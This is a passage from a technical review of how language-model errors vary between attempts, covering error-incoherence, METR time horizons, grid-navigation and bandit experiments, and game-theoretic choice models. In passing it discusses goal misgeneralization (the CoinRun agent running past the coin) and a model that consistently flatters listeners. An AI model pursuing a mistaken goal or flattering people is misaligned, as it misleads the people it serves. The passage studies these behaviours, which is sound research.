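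Averaging makes the final choice worse for the model that answers B 60% of the time. Its single answers are right 40% of the time, but as E grows, the top option after averaging is eventually always B, which is wrong. The variance falls simply because the samples are independent, so the fall doesn't show whether serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because many actions cannot be undone and tried again.

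### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The first version of the study called its measure simply "incoherence" and drew broad conclusions about future AI systems. Critics replied that most people would take the word to mean muddled reasoning or the lack of a stable goal. On this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero, and a very accurate model can score close to one. Inconsistency isn't always a fault, since random play can be optimal in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

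Hägele and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence", explained that it covers only consistency between attempts, and agreed that some passages had overstated the implications for alignment. Their blog post now states that the measure is separate from how often errors occur and describes its relationship with model size as inconsistent. They still regard the rise in error-incoherence with reasoning length as their most robust finding.

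One objection was that this rise is trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are a kind of variance. The squared version of the measure does not behave that way. If a model gets a question wrong with probability e, and q is the share of its wrong answers that go to each wrong option, then

error-incoherence = 1 − e(1 + Σq²)/2

If the mix of wrong answers stays the same, a higher error rate lowers the measure. The measure can rise with difficulty only if the wrong answers become more varied, or if more of the errors come from questions that the model sometimes gets right. The result is therefore informative about how models fail on long problems.

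Critics objected more convincingly to inferring a model's goals from its variance. The small network in the valley experiment had no other goal to pursue, so its bias may reflect only a lack of ability. A model that always answers B to a science question may have learned a false fact. The researchers replied that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would appear as bias. That is true, but bias has many other causes.

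Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training objective and the intended one. They expect bias to dominate the error of capable models where such a mismatch exists. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example of a failure their tasks leave out, and its errors would probably have looked consistent in repeated trials.

### Why high variance does not establish temperature noise

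Temperature noise makes errors vary between attempts, but so do many other noise models. In the 100-junction maze, the agent with β = 5 has an error-incoherence of 0.75. If we swap its error rates between the junctions where a mistake loses little and those where it loses a lot, so that it errs mostly at the latter, its error-incoherence is still 0.75, but it loses 10.9 per run instead of 3.4. Error-incoherence cannot be used to tell whether errors depend on value gaps, because its formula does not include them.

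It doesn't require a single β either. The agent that guesses at 28 high-penalty junctions and is perfect everywhere else has an error-incoherence of 0.5, but its β is zero at those junctions and effectively infinite at the others.

Multiple-choice questions, like positions in Nim, can be used to check whether a single β describes a model's errors. If every question has four options and the same reward for a right answer, temperature noise gives the same chance of success on all of them. In the MMLU results that Hägele and colleagues report, accuracy was lower for groups of questions with longer reasoning. A single β therefore can't describe the final answers, even though many of the errors varied between attempts.

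Some of the variance may not be random. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt, so a model that always answered A with one set and always B with another would count as inconsistent, even though its answer depended entirely on the prompt. Comparing the variance among samples from the same prompt with the variance between prompts would separate random variation from the effect of the prompt. The variance also depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 for Qwen3. A different setting would have changed the variance without changing what the network had learned.

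### Success rates on individual problems

An average success rate of 50% can mean that a model solves every problem half the time, or that it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Repeated attempts can distinguish these cases. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.5 on every problem, fifty attempts would leave fewer than one problem in 10¹⁵ unsolved.

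Suppose instead that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate on the first attempt is still 50%, but the share of problems left unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 2% after fifty attempts. The unsolved problems are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k, so how fast the unsolved share falls depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to pᵇ for small p, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b).

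In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues used this argument to explain how performance improves with repeated sampling. Failure on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as independence predicts. Improvement over whole sets of problems followed a much slower power law because the sets included a long tail of problems on which models almost never succeeded.

This is strong evidence that competence varies between problems. It would also rule out a single β if all the problems had the same number of possible answers and the same reward for success. But a proof has far more possible wrong versions than a multiple-choice question has wrong options, so differences in the number of alternatives could explain part of the spread. We also can't tell from a very low success rate whether the model repeats one misconception or produces a different wrong proof each time.

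### Wrong answers that models share

Comparing different models shows whether some wrong answers are more likely than others. If errors came only from temperature noise, wrong answers with the same score would be equally likely. On a four-option question where all wrong answers score zero, two independent models that both err would therefore choose the same wrong answer one time in three. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of leaderboard questions, models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in the same year that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Hägele and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that errors are becoming more similar across models.

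Two models can often make the same errors even when each model's answers vary between samples. Suppose two models each answer A, the right option, 40% of the time, B 45% of the time, and C and D 7.5% each. When both are wrong, they choose the same option 59% of the time. Yet each has an error-incoherence of 0.52, meaning that slightly more than half of its error counts as variance. Repeating the question to either model would produce fairly inconsistent answers, while comparing the two would show that both choose B most often.

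Models could have these preferences in common because of shared training text and similar training methods. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because models that give the true answer would all be marked wrong in the same way. Researchers therefore need to check shared errors by hand before treating them as shared misconceptions.

### A constant failure rate on long tasks

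For long tasks, the simplest form of random error is a slip that is equally likely at every moment. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to measurements by METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives agents software and research tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

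Suppose each minute of human work carries the same chance of a fatal mistake, whatever has happened before. If an agent's 50% horizon is h, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling the length squares the success rate, as when an agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives

80% horizon / 50% horizon = log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32

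Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the uncertainty.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much further from the prediction. METR's statement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

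METR then revised its set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. In a discussion of the new results, a METR researcher gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what he thought was the same model, which would make the ratio 0.13. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, and implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so the ratio is again around 0.1. The comparison is hard to extend to later models because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

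### Failure rates that seem to decline

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes with time. The curve gives a success rate of exp(−(λt)^κ), where λ sets the overall level of risk. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task gets longer, and the ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/κ), which is 0.15 when κ = 0.6.

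Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, which led Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes Opus 4.5 as a remaining puzzle. Its ratio of 0.09 would require κ ≈ 0.48, between the typical model's 0.6 and the 0.37 that Hamilton found for humans, yet its fitted κ was similar to that of other models. Ord suspects that the data for any one model are too noisy to settle this.

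METR records only whether each attempt succeeded, so these curves compare short tasks with long ones and do not show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could make the failure rate decline even if each task had a constant rate.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and of 18 hours on the other 60%. Its average success rate is

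0.4 × 2^(−t/0.5) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/18)

with t in hours. This falls to 80% at 28 minutes and to 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The agent soon begins to fail on the first kind of task but can work for hours on the second. This is one way that uneven competence could give such a low ratio, though many other mixtures would fit equally well.

### Other reasons for a low 80% horizon

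METR does not measure the two horizons separately. It fits one S-shaped curve to each model's results and reads both values from it:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here s controls how steeply success falls with length, and the ratio of the horizons is (1/4)^(1/s), so anything that flattens the fitted curve lowers the ratio.

Even the steepness of this curve can be explained without uneven competence. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt at a task as a contest between random draws. The task gets one draw per unit of its length, the model gets a number of draws that depends on its ability, and the model succeeds if it has the highest draw. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so with n_M draws for the model and n_T for the task, the success rate is n_M / (n_M + n_T). This is METR's curve with s = 1, which gives a ratio of 0.25. The paper's fitted value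 of s is 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ranges from 0.71 to 1.13 for other models. Errors in the measured task lengths would push the fitted values below 1. A ratio of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, but a ratio of 0.09 needs more explanation because it corresponds to s ≈ 0.58.

A few failures on very easy tasks can change the estimated horizons a lot, because METR's curve allows almost no failures on short tasks and has to flatten to fit them. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to above 0.2, about halfway from its original value to Ord's 0.32. Such failures could come from a small chance of lapsing on any task or from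 a few short tasks that the model always gets wrong.

The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses for tasks without timings are within a factor of four. If a long task is recorded as short, an agent that fails it looks unreliable on short tasks. Correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by 20% and reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by 30%, which would raise a ratio of 0.1 between the 80% and 50% horizons to 0.17. METR considers both corrections very uncertain and cannot rule out that either is zero.

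Part of the low ratio for Opus 4.5 came from a mistake in METR's calculation. Until March 2026, its fitting method penalized steep curves, which generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also found that using one steepness for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than fitting a separate steepness for each model, which casts doubt on whether Opus 4.5's curve is unusually flat.

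There is still good evidence that difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the model put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. The size of that difference is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for randomly picked tasks that were about twice METR's published values. He suspects that the lower figures come from treating rough estimates of human time as exact.

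Individual tasks can also shift a model's horizon considerably. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that involve optimizing a program or model. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR considers the scores genuine because Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks and Opus 4.6 is strong at optimization problems generally.

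Repeated attempts at the same task test for uneven competence more directly than the ratio of two fitted horizons does. METR usually runs each model eight times on every task. If all tasks at a model's 50% horizon had a true success rate of 50%, the eight attempts would all succeed or all fail on fewer than 1% of them. A much larger share would mean that the model reliably solves some tasks of that length and reliably fails others. Using only tasks that several people had completed under timed conditions would reduce the risk of mistaking errors in the human times for differences in competence.

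## Language-model agents in small tasks with known optimal policies

Researchers can measure how much a language model's mistakes vary between attempts by sampling it repeatedly. In small grid worlds and games, they can also measure how much reward each mistake loses, because a planner can compute the best move in every state.

### Shortest routes through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested grid navigation in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, one symbol per square, and chose one of four directions. The prompt asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers generated 300 grids in five sizes and six wall densities, from empty rooms to mazes without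 loops, and ran the model ten times on each. They used a search algorithm to identify the moves on a shortest route.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Walls lowered it more, from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in mazes. The 100% figure covers empty rooms of all five sizes, so larger grids lowered the share only when they had inner walls. The model's choices also varied more between runs on harder grids.

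Value gaps explain little of this pattern. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. Moving one square always changes the distance to the goal by one step, so a wrong move into an open square lowers the total reward by 2, one for the step and one for undoing it. Walking into a wall lowers it by 1, because the agent stays in place. These losses are the same at every distance and in every grid size. Under temperature noise, the error rate can therefore depend only on how many of the four moves are right, how many hit a wall and how many lead away from the goal.

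A corridor in a maze has one right move, one move back and two walls. Temperature noise gives the right move a probability of

1 / (1 + 2e^(−β) + e^(−2β))

which equals 66.6% when β is about 1.5. In an empty room with the goal somewhere up and to the right, two moves are right and two lead away. The same β then predicts a correct choice 1/(1 + e^(−2β)) = 95% of the time, and less often beside a wall or in line with the goal. Yet the model made almost no mistakes in 500 runs through empty rooms. A β large enough to fit those runs would predict far fewer mistakes in mazes than the model made.

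If the model discounted later rewards, the value gaps between actions would be smaller far from the goal, and it would make more mistakes there. Accuracy did fall with distance, roughly in a straight line up to about 20 steps. But at a given distance, discounting gives the same value gaps regardless of grid size, and Arghal and colleagues found that accuracy still fell with grid size when they controlled for distance and wall density. The model's competence therefore depends on the state in a way that value gaps don't capture.

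One possible cause is that the model misjudges where things are in a crowded grid. To test this, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. The best moves on the reconstructed and true maps agreed 83.9% of the time, so mistakes unrelated to the reconstruction would have been optimal on the reconstructed map much less often.

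The match could still arise because difficult grids cause errors in both the probe's reconstruction and the model's choice. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the true grid better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). When the researchers replaced the internal activity at a single layer with activity from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 trials. Replacing it at every layer did change the move. The probes can read some information about the map, but these trials don't show that the model uses that information to choose.

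### Rotated and reflected grids

Arghal and colleagues also changed the grids without making them harder. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the success rate or the share of optimal moves across the 300 pairs of grids, with p-values between 0.18 and 0.95. Temperature noise would produce this result, because the changes leave the value gaps the same. The researchers conclude that the model's behavior depends on relevant features of the task, not incidental ones.

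The test supports a weaker conclusion because it can't detect a directional bias unless the original grids favored one direction. Suppose the model performed perfectly when the goal was on the right and poorly when it was on the left. Reflecting a random collection of grids would improve its performance on about half of them and worsen it on the other half, so the test would show no overall shift. Measuring the absolute change in performance within each pair of grids would be more informative.

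GPT-OSS-20B does seem to have such a bias before it starts reasoning. Okcu and colleagues used the same model in their 9 × 9 grid with a locked door, and made it choose immediately after reading the prompt. In states where it would later move right, it already gave that move an average probability of 66%. The corresponding figures were 37% for left and 14% each for up and down. If the model's first preferences did not depend on the grid, the four figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 131%, so the model was already using some information from the grid. But it still had a clear preference for right, which reasoning had to overcome. All the runs used one layout, which may have encouraged the preference.

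### A key with nothing to unlock

In another set of grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a locked door on the way to the goal, so the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

Whether 75% is high depends on how often random mistakes would lead toward the key. If the key is equally likely to lie in any direction, about half of random wrong moves in an open room lead toward it. The share is lower near walls, because a move into a wall brings the agent no closer. It also depends on where the key is relative to the goal. If the goal is up and to the right and the key is down and to the left, every wrong move in an open room leads toward the key, so random mistakes would give 100%.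 They would give 0% if the key were just beyond the goal. Researchers could get the right baseline by removing the key from the same grid and measuring the share of wrong moves toward the square where it had been.

The model also made few mistakes. It chose optimally 97.2% of the time, so 100 runs of ten moves each would contain only about 28 wrong moves. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across runs, which suggests that a few runs contained most of the mistakes. The 75% figure is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that keys attract the model.

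A second experiment, which offered two equally short routes to the goal with a useless key on one of them, gives better evidence. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it had no preference between the routes, it would pick up the key in more than 60 of 100 independent runs only about 2% of the time. But it might have preferred that route anyway, perhaps because of its bias to the right, so the result should also be compared with how often it took the same route when no key was there.

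Taking the route with the key isn't a mistake, because both routes have the same value. With temperature noise, the model would choose each route half the time. Under the formula for fine-tuning with a reference model, options with equal rewards instead keep the odds the reference model gave them. The researchers similarly suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions do not fully suppress this association.

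### Randomness enters during reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it states a move. Arghal and colleagues report that by the time it reaches the move, the probability of one option is close to 1. Fitting temperature noise to that last step would therefore give an almost infinite β. But the model makes different moves in the same state on different runs, so the variation must arise earlier, as it samples the tokens of its reasoning.

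For this reason the researchers estimated the model's policy by counting how often it chose each move. This method can underestimate variation in rarely visited squares, because the policy always looks perfectly consistent in a square the agent reaches only once.

The prompts contained the current grid but no record of earlier moves. Mistakes on repeated visits to the same state are therefore independent by design, which is also what the temperature-noise explanation predicts. A systematic error can still appear as a high probability of the same wrong move on every visit.

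Okcu and colleagues tracked how the model's choice forms by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points and making it pick a move immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed about six times per decision on average, and typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

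Reasoning introduced mistakes almost as often as it corrected them. In a closer study of 46 decisions, the model's preferred move changed from suboptimal to optimal 182 times and from optimal to suboptimal 161 times. The researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state at each point, such as whether it had the key and which neighboring squares were walls. In 66 of the 161 changes for the worse, it answered all six correctly both before and after. Errors about those six facts can't have caused these changes, although misjudging the route further ahead could have.

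Early sentences strongly influence what follows. When the researchers combined one grid with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave 60% to 67% probability to the move from that other decision, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had made for the grid. In another test, they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This changed its preferred move in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

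A random slip early in the reasoning can become a confident wrong move. Slips within one chain of reasoning depend on each other, even when separate attempts are independent. The chance that a slip leads to a wrong move may depend on the length and content of the reasoning as well as on the value gap.

### A value model fitted to the model's moves

Okcu and colleagues went on to infer what the model valued from 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. They used one-step inverse reinforcement learning, which compares actions only by the states they lead to:

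p(a|s) = exp(βg(s′_a)) / Σ_b exp(βg(s′_b))

Here s′_a is the state that action a leads to, and g is the inferred value of a state. The choice rule has the same form as temperature noise, but with g in place of the true Q\*. The researchers modeled g as a weighted sum of numbers taken from the network's internal activity and chose the weights that made the observed moves most probable.

Two fitted models then predicted the agent's moves in states left out of the fitting. The model of its choices after reasoning was right 45.2% of the time, and the model of its choices without reasoning was right 29.2% of the time. Random guessing among four actions would be right 25% of the time, but that is a lenient standard for the 29.2% figure. The choices without reasoning were heavily imbalanced, so always guessing the most common move would also have beaten 25%.

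An agent's randomness limits how accurately anyone can predict its moves. If it chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time in a given state, nobody can predict it correctly on more than 60% of visits. Prediction accuracy should therefore be judged against how often the agent makes its most common move in each state.

The same kind of value model predicted optimal moves much better than the agent's own moves. In a separate grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the model to optimal moves instead of the agent's, using the same internal features and fitting procedure. Accuracy on held-out data rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the features contained enough information to rank moves correctly in that grid. The model fitted to the agent's own moves predicted an optimal move only 36.9% of the time.

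Systematic errors could explain this. If the agent's errors had come from temperature noise on the task's reward, its most likely move would have been optimal in every state, and with enough data the fitted model should have learned to predict optimal moves. But overfitting could also explain it. Each state has at least 8,640 features, while the grid with the locked door has only 142 states. With so many weights, a model can fit the noise in a few choices and then predict badly elsewhere. Optimal moves contain no such noise, so they are easier to learn from the same features.

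Other choices in the method could also lower the accuracy. The method assumes that a state's value is a linear function of its features, but Arghal and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered far less of the map from the same network than a nonlinear one did. The features after reasoning may describe the next move more than the state. Okcu and colleagues also had to drop any state where one of the four moves led somewhere the agent had never been, which removed some of the less familiar parts of the grid. A fit of 45.2% therefore doesn't refute temperature noise by itself, since the value function could be wrong instead.

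In an appendix, Okcu and colleagues repeat their analysis with several values of β and report the same qualitative results. This is expected, because halving the weights in g cancels a doubling of β, apart from small effects of the penalty on large weights and the limited training time. The check shows that the results don't depend on the arbitrary choice of β = 1, but it doesn't test whether one β fits every state. That would require holding g fixed and letting β differ between, say, corridors and doors.

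### The belief–action gap

To separate a wrong picture of the state from a poor choice given that picture, Okcu and colleagues combine the inferred values with a decoded belief. The belief is a probability for each possible state, which they read from the network's activity with probes. The belief–action gap for a chosen action a is

R = max_b E[g(s′_b)] − E[g(s′_a)]

where E averages over the decoded belief. It is the expected value that the agent gives up by choosing a instead of the action that looks best under that belief. A second quantity measures how much the agent would gain by knowing the state before it chose:

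I = E[max_b g(s′_b)] − max_b E[g(s′_b)]

Suppose the agent may be on either of two squares. On the first, going left leads to a value of 2 and going right leads to 0. On the second, the values are reversed. If the belief puts all its weight on the first square and the agent goes right, R is 2 and I is 0. If the belief is split equally between the squares, both actions have an expected value of 1, so R is 0 whatever the agent does. Knowing the square would raise the expected value from 1 to 2, so I is 1.

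Across all 3,194 decisions, R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, while the I term rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Their sum, the expected loss compared with the best choice in each possible state, fell from 0.681 to 0.582. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

The decoded beliefs became much less precise, with the probe identifying the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. As the two-square example shows, a vaguer belief can reduce R even if the agent's choices don't improve. This could also affect the cases where every probe was correct, because the decoded beliefs became more spread out there too. Calculating R for random moves under the same beliefs would show how much of the fall comes from this effect.

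The two figures also come from separate value models, which need not share a scale. Expressing R as a share of the total loss removes the difference in scale, and that share still fell from 69% to 46%. A vaguer belief would also lower it, though. The value model also fits the moves made after reasoning better than those made before. This matters because a large R may mean either that the agent failed to act on its values or that the researchers failed to identify them. The fall in R is therefore consistent with the agent choosing better after reasoning, but doesn't establish that it did.

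### Greedy choices among buttons

Some errors lose little reward each time but add up to a large loss when an agent keeps making them. The standard task for studying them is the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payouts. It has to balance pressing the best button it has found so far against trying others that may be better.

Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second, untried button gives either 0.9 every time or nothing, with equal probability. With ten presses left, trying the new button immediately and then keeping the better of the two earns 0.45 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.75 on average. Pressing the familiar button once more before trying the new one earns 6.55, a value gap of 0.2. An agent that never tries the new button earns 5, which is 1.75 less than the optimum. With temperature noise and β = 5, the agent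 would choose the familiar button 27% of the time on early presses, and would go nine presses without trying the new one in fewer than one run in 100,000. Temperature noise with that β therefore can't explain why an agent regularly fails to explore.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's open Gemma 2 language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandits, with 50 presses on each. Even when they reasoned before each choice, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on ten-button bandits, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45%.

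Trying fewer buttons isn't always wrong. Agents are usually compared with the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as that button is pressed more. UCB works well over long periods but isn't exactly optimal for 50 presses. With twenty buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB over 50 presses, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short horizon.

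The researchers tested this more directly by having the models try every button at the start. This improved performance more than any other method they tested and brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB. The model could choose well once it had seen all the payouts, so its losses came mainly from failing to explore.

The smallest model also had a frequency bias. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories that repeated one button up to 100 times in a row. It chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button gave low rewards, and its choices became more certain as the repetitions increased. The largest model was still greedy but had little frequency bias. It chose the most frequent button 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice among ten buttons.

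Schmied and colleagues call a third pattern the knowing–doing gap. They asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they were correct, the model often made a greedy choice, picking the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The results section reports 58% greedy choices and 21% optimal ones, while the introduction gives 64% for greedy choices. The blocked moves that Okcu and colleagues describe are similar, because the model could report the fact it needed but still chose wrongly.

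Extra training reduced these errors. After reinforcement learning on bandits, the smallest model tried a larger share of the buttons, up 12 percentage points, and its frequency bias weakened but persisted for long repetitions. A bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. When trained to imitate UCB instead, the model lost about as little reward as UCB. Even the smallest network could therefore represent a much better policy, as the AlphaZero agents could in Chomp once they had a solver's labels.

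Training can lower an agent's regret without removing a systematic error. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that fine-tuned bandit agents lost less reward and kept this advantage over periods six times longer than those in training, but their policies were still short-sighted. The paper attributes this to the training data, which contains few useful examples of exploration and many of pressing a button already known to be good.

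### Choice models from behavioral game theory

In games against another player, the value of a move depends on what the other player does. Behavioral game theory studies how people depart from equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. One of its models, quantal response, applies the temperature-noise formula to each move's expected payoff, with a precision λ in place of β.

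Another approach assumes that players reason through a limited number of steps. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. A level-1 player makes the same choice every time, so its deviation from equilibrium is systematic.

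Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a model combining the two ideas to 22 language models playing 13 games. In it, a fraction τᵏe^(−τ)/k! of choices come from level k, where τ is the average level. Each level responds to the levels below it with precision λ = γk, where γ is a property of the game, so choices made with deeper reasoning are more sensitive to payoffs.

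The mixture produces different errors from temperature noise. Level 0 has zero precision, so its choices are random regardless of the stakes. Suppose there are two options whose payoffs don't depend on the opponent, with τ = 1 and γ = 2. A mistake that loses 1 happens 23% of the time, and one that loses 2 happens 19% of the time. Under temperature noise, doubling the loss would reduce the error rate from 23% to about 8%. In the mixture it cannot fall below 18%, because 37% of choices come from level 0 and half of those are wrong.

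Jia and colleagues estimated τ and γ separately for each game. This allows for differences between games but doesn't test whether one precision would fit them all. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, but no model led in every one, and smaller models sometimes did as well or better. If a single level of precision determined performance in every game, the ranking should have been similar across games, apart from sampling error.

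Estimates of depth are also uncertain because some games can't distinguish all levels of reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a player at any level above zero would defect. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) argues that many games in earlier studies of language models can't identify arbitrary depths of reasoning. It builds and adapts games in which different levels lead to different choices, and uses them to test four models up to a depth of ten.

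*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a language model adopts a level of strategic reasoning at the start of a game and keeps it, and that the type of game largely determines the level. If so, the model would deviate in the same way each round instead of making independent errors, and the deviation would differ between types of game. The paper argues that a realistic simulation of human players needs a mixture of such player types, and that random noise around the best response is not enough.

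*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) also applied models of limited reasoning depth. It found that reasoning models showed deeper strategic thinking than standard ones, and often deeper than that of typical human subjects. Standard models improved with enough feedback, so assigning each language model a single fixed depth would miss that learning.

### Fitting a choice model when the goal is unknown

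The same formula can describe what a language model says. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used situations in which someone who has, for example, baked a cake asks a speaker for an opinion of it. The model receives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses among eight replies such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

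Murthy and colleagues applied a cognitive model of human politeness to language models. The cognitive model assigns each reply a value, which is a weighted sum of how informative the reply is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the speaker's intended balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of a reply is proportional to exp(α × value), so α has the same role as β. Estimated together with the weights, α averaged 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's.

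The fitted model predicted held-out choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. If the error was measured on probabilities, the typical prediction was still off by about 17 percentage points. Random parameters are also a weak baseline. A stricter comparison would be a version with a separate α for each star rating, which would show whether sensitivity to value varies between situations.

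This task has no independently known optimum. A high α means that the model's choices closely follow the fitted values, whether or not those choices are good. A model that consistently flattered everyone could have both a high α and a large weight on the listener's feelings. All the data come from one kind of task, so the same α may not describe the model's behavior in others.

Therefore, neither Jia and colleagues nor Murthy and colleagues show that one β holds across tasks. The grid worlds are a more direct test of this for GPT-OSS-20B because their value gaps are known in advance. A single β doesn't fit both mazes and empty rooms, even though the instructions and the four moves are the same.

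### Small models and frontier systems

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models much less capable than current frontier models. Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting and report that it does not finish reasoning about large or crowded grids even with 10,000 tokens. Schmied and colleagues describe their Gemma models as small to medium-sized and say that frontier models still need study. The commercial models in the study of polite speech date from 2024 and 2025.

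As model size increased from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the bias toward frequent buttons nearly disappeared, but greediness remained. Because size affected these two errors so differently, they can't be used to predict which others a much larger model would keep.

Some evidence suggests that earlier frontier models had this difficulty too, not only small ones. Schmied and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ruoss and colleagues, which found that the leading models of the time barely beat a random opponent at text-based tic-tac-toe. But after reinforcement learning on the game, the smallest Gemma model drew on average against a strong search program when the prompt listed the legal moves, so poor play before such training is weak evidence of what a model can learn.

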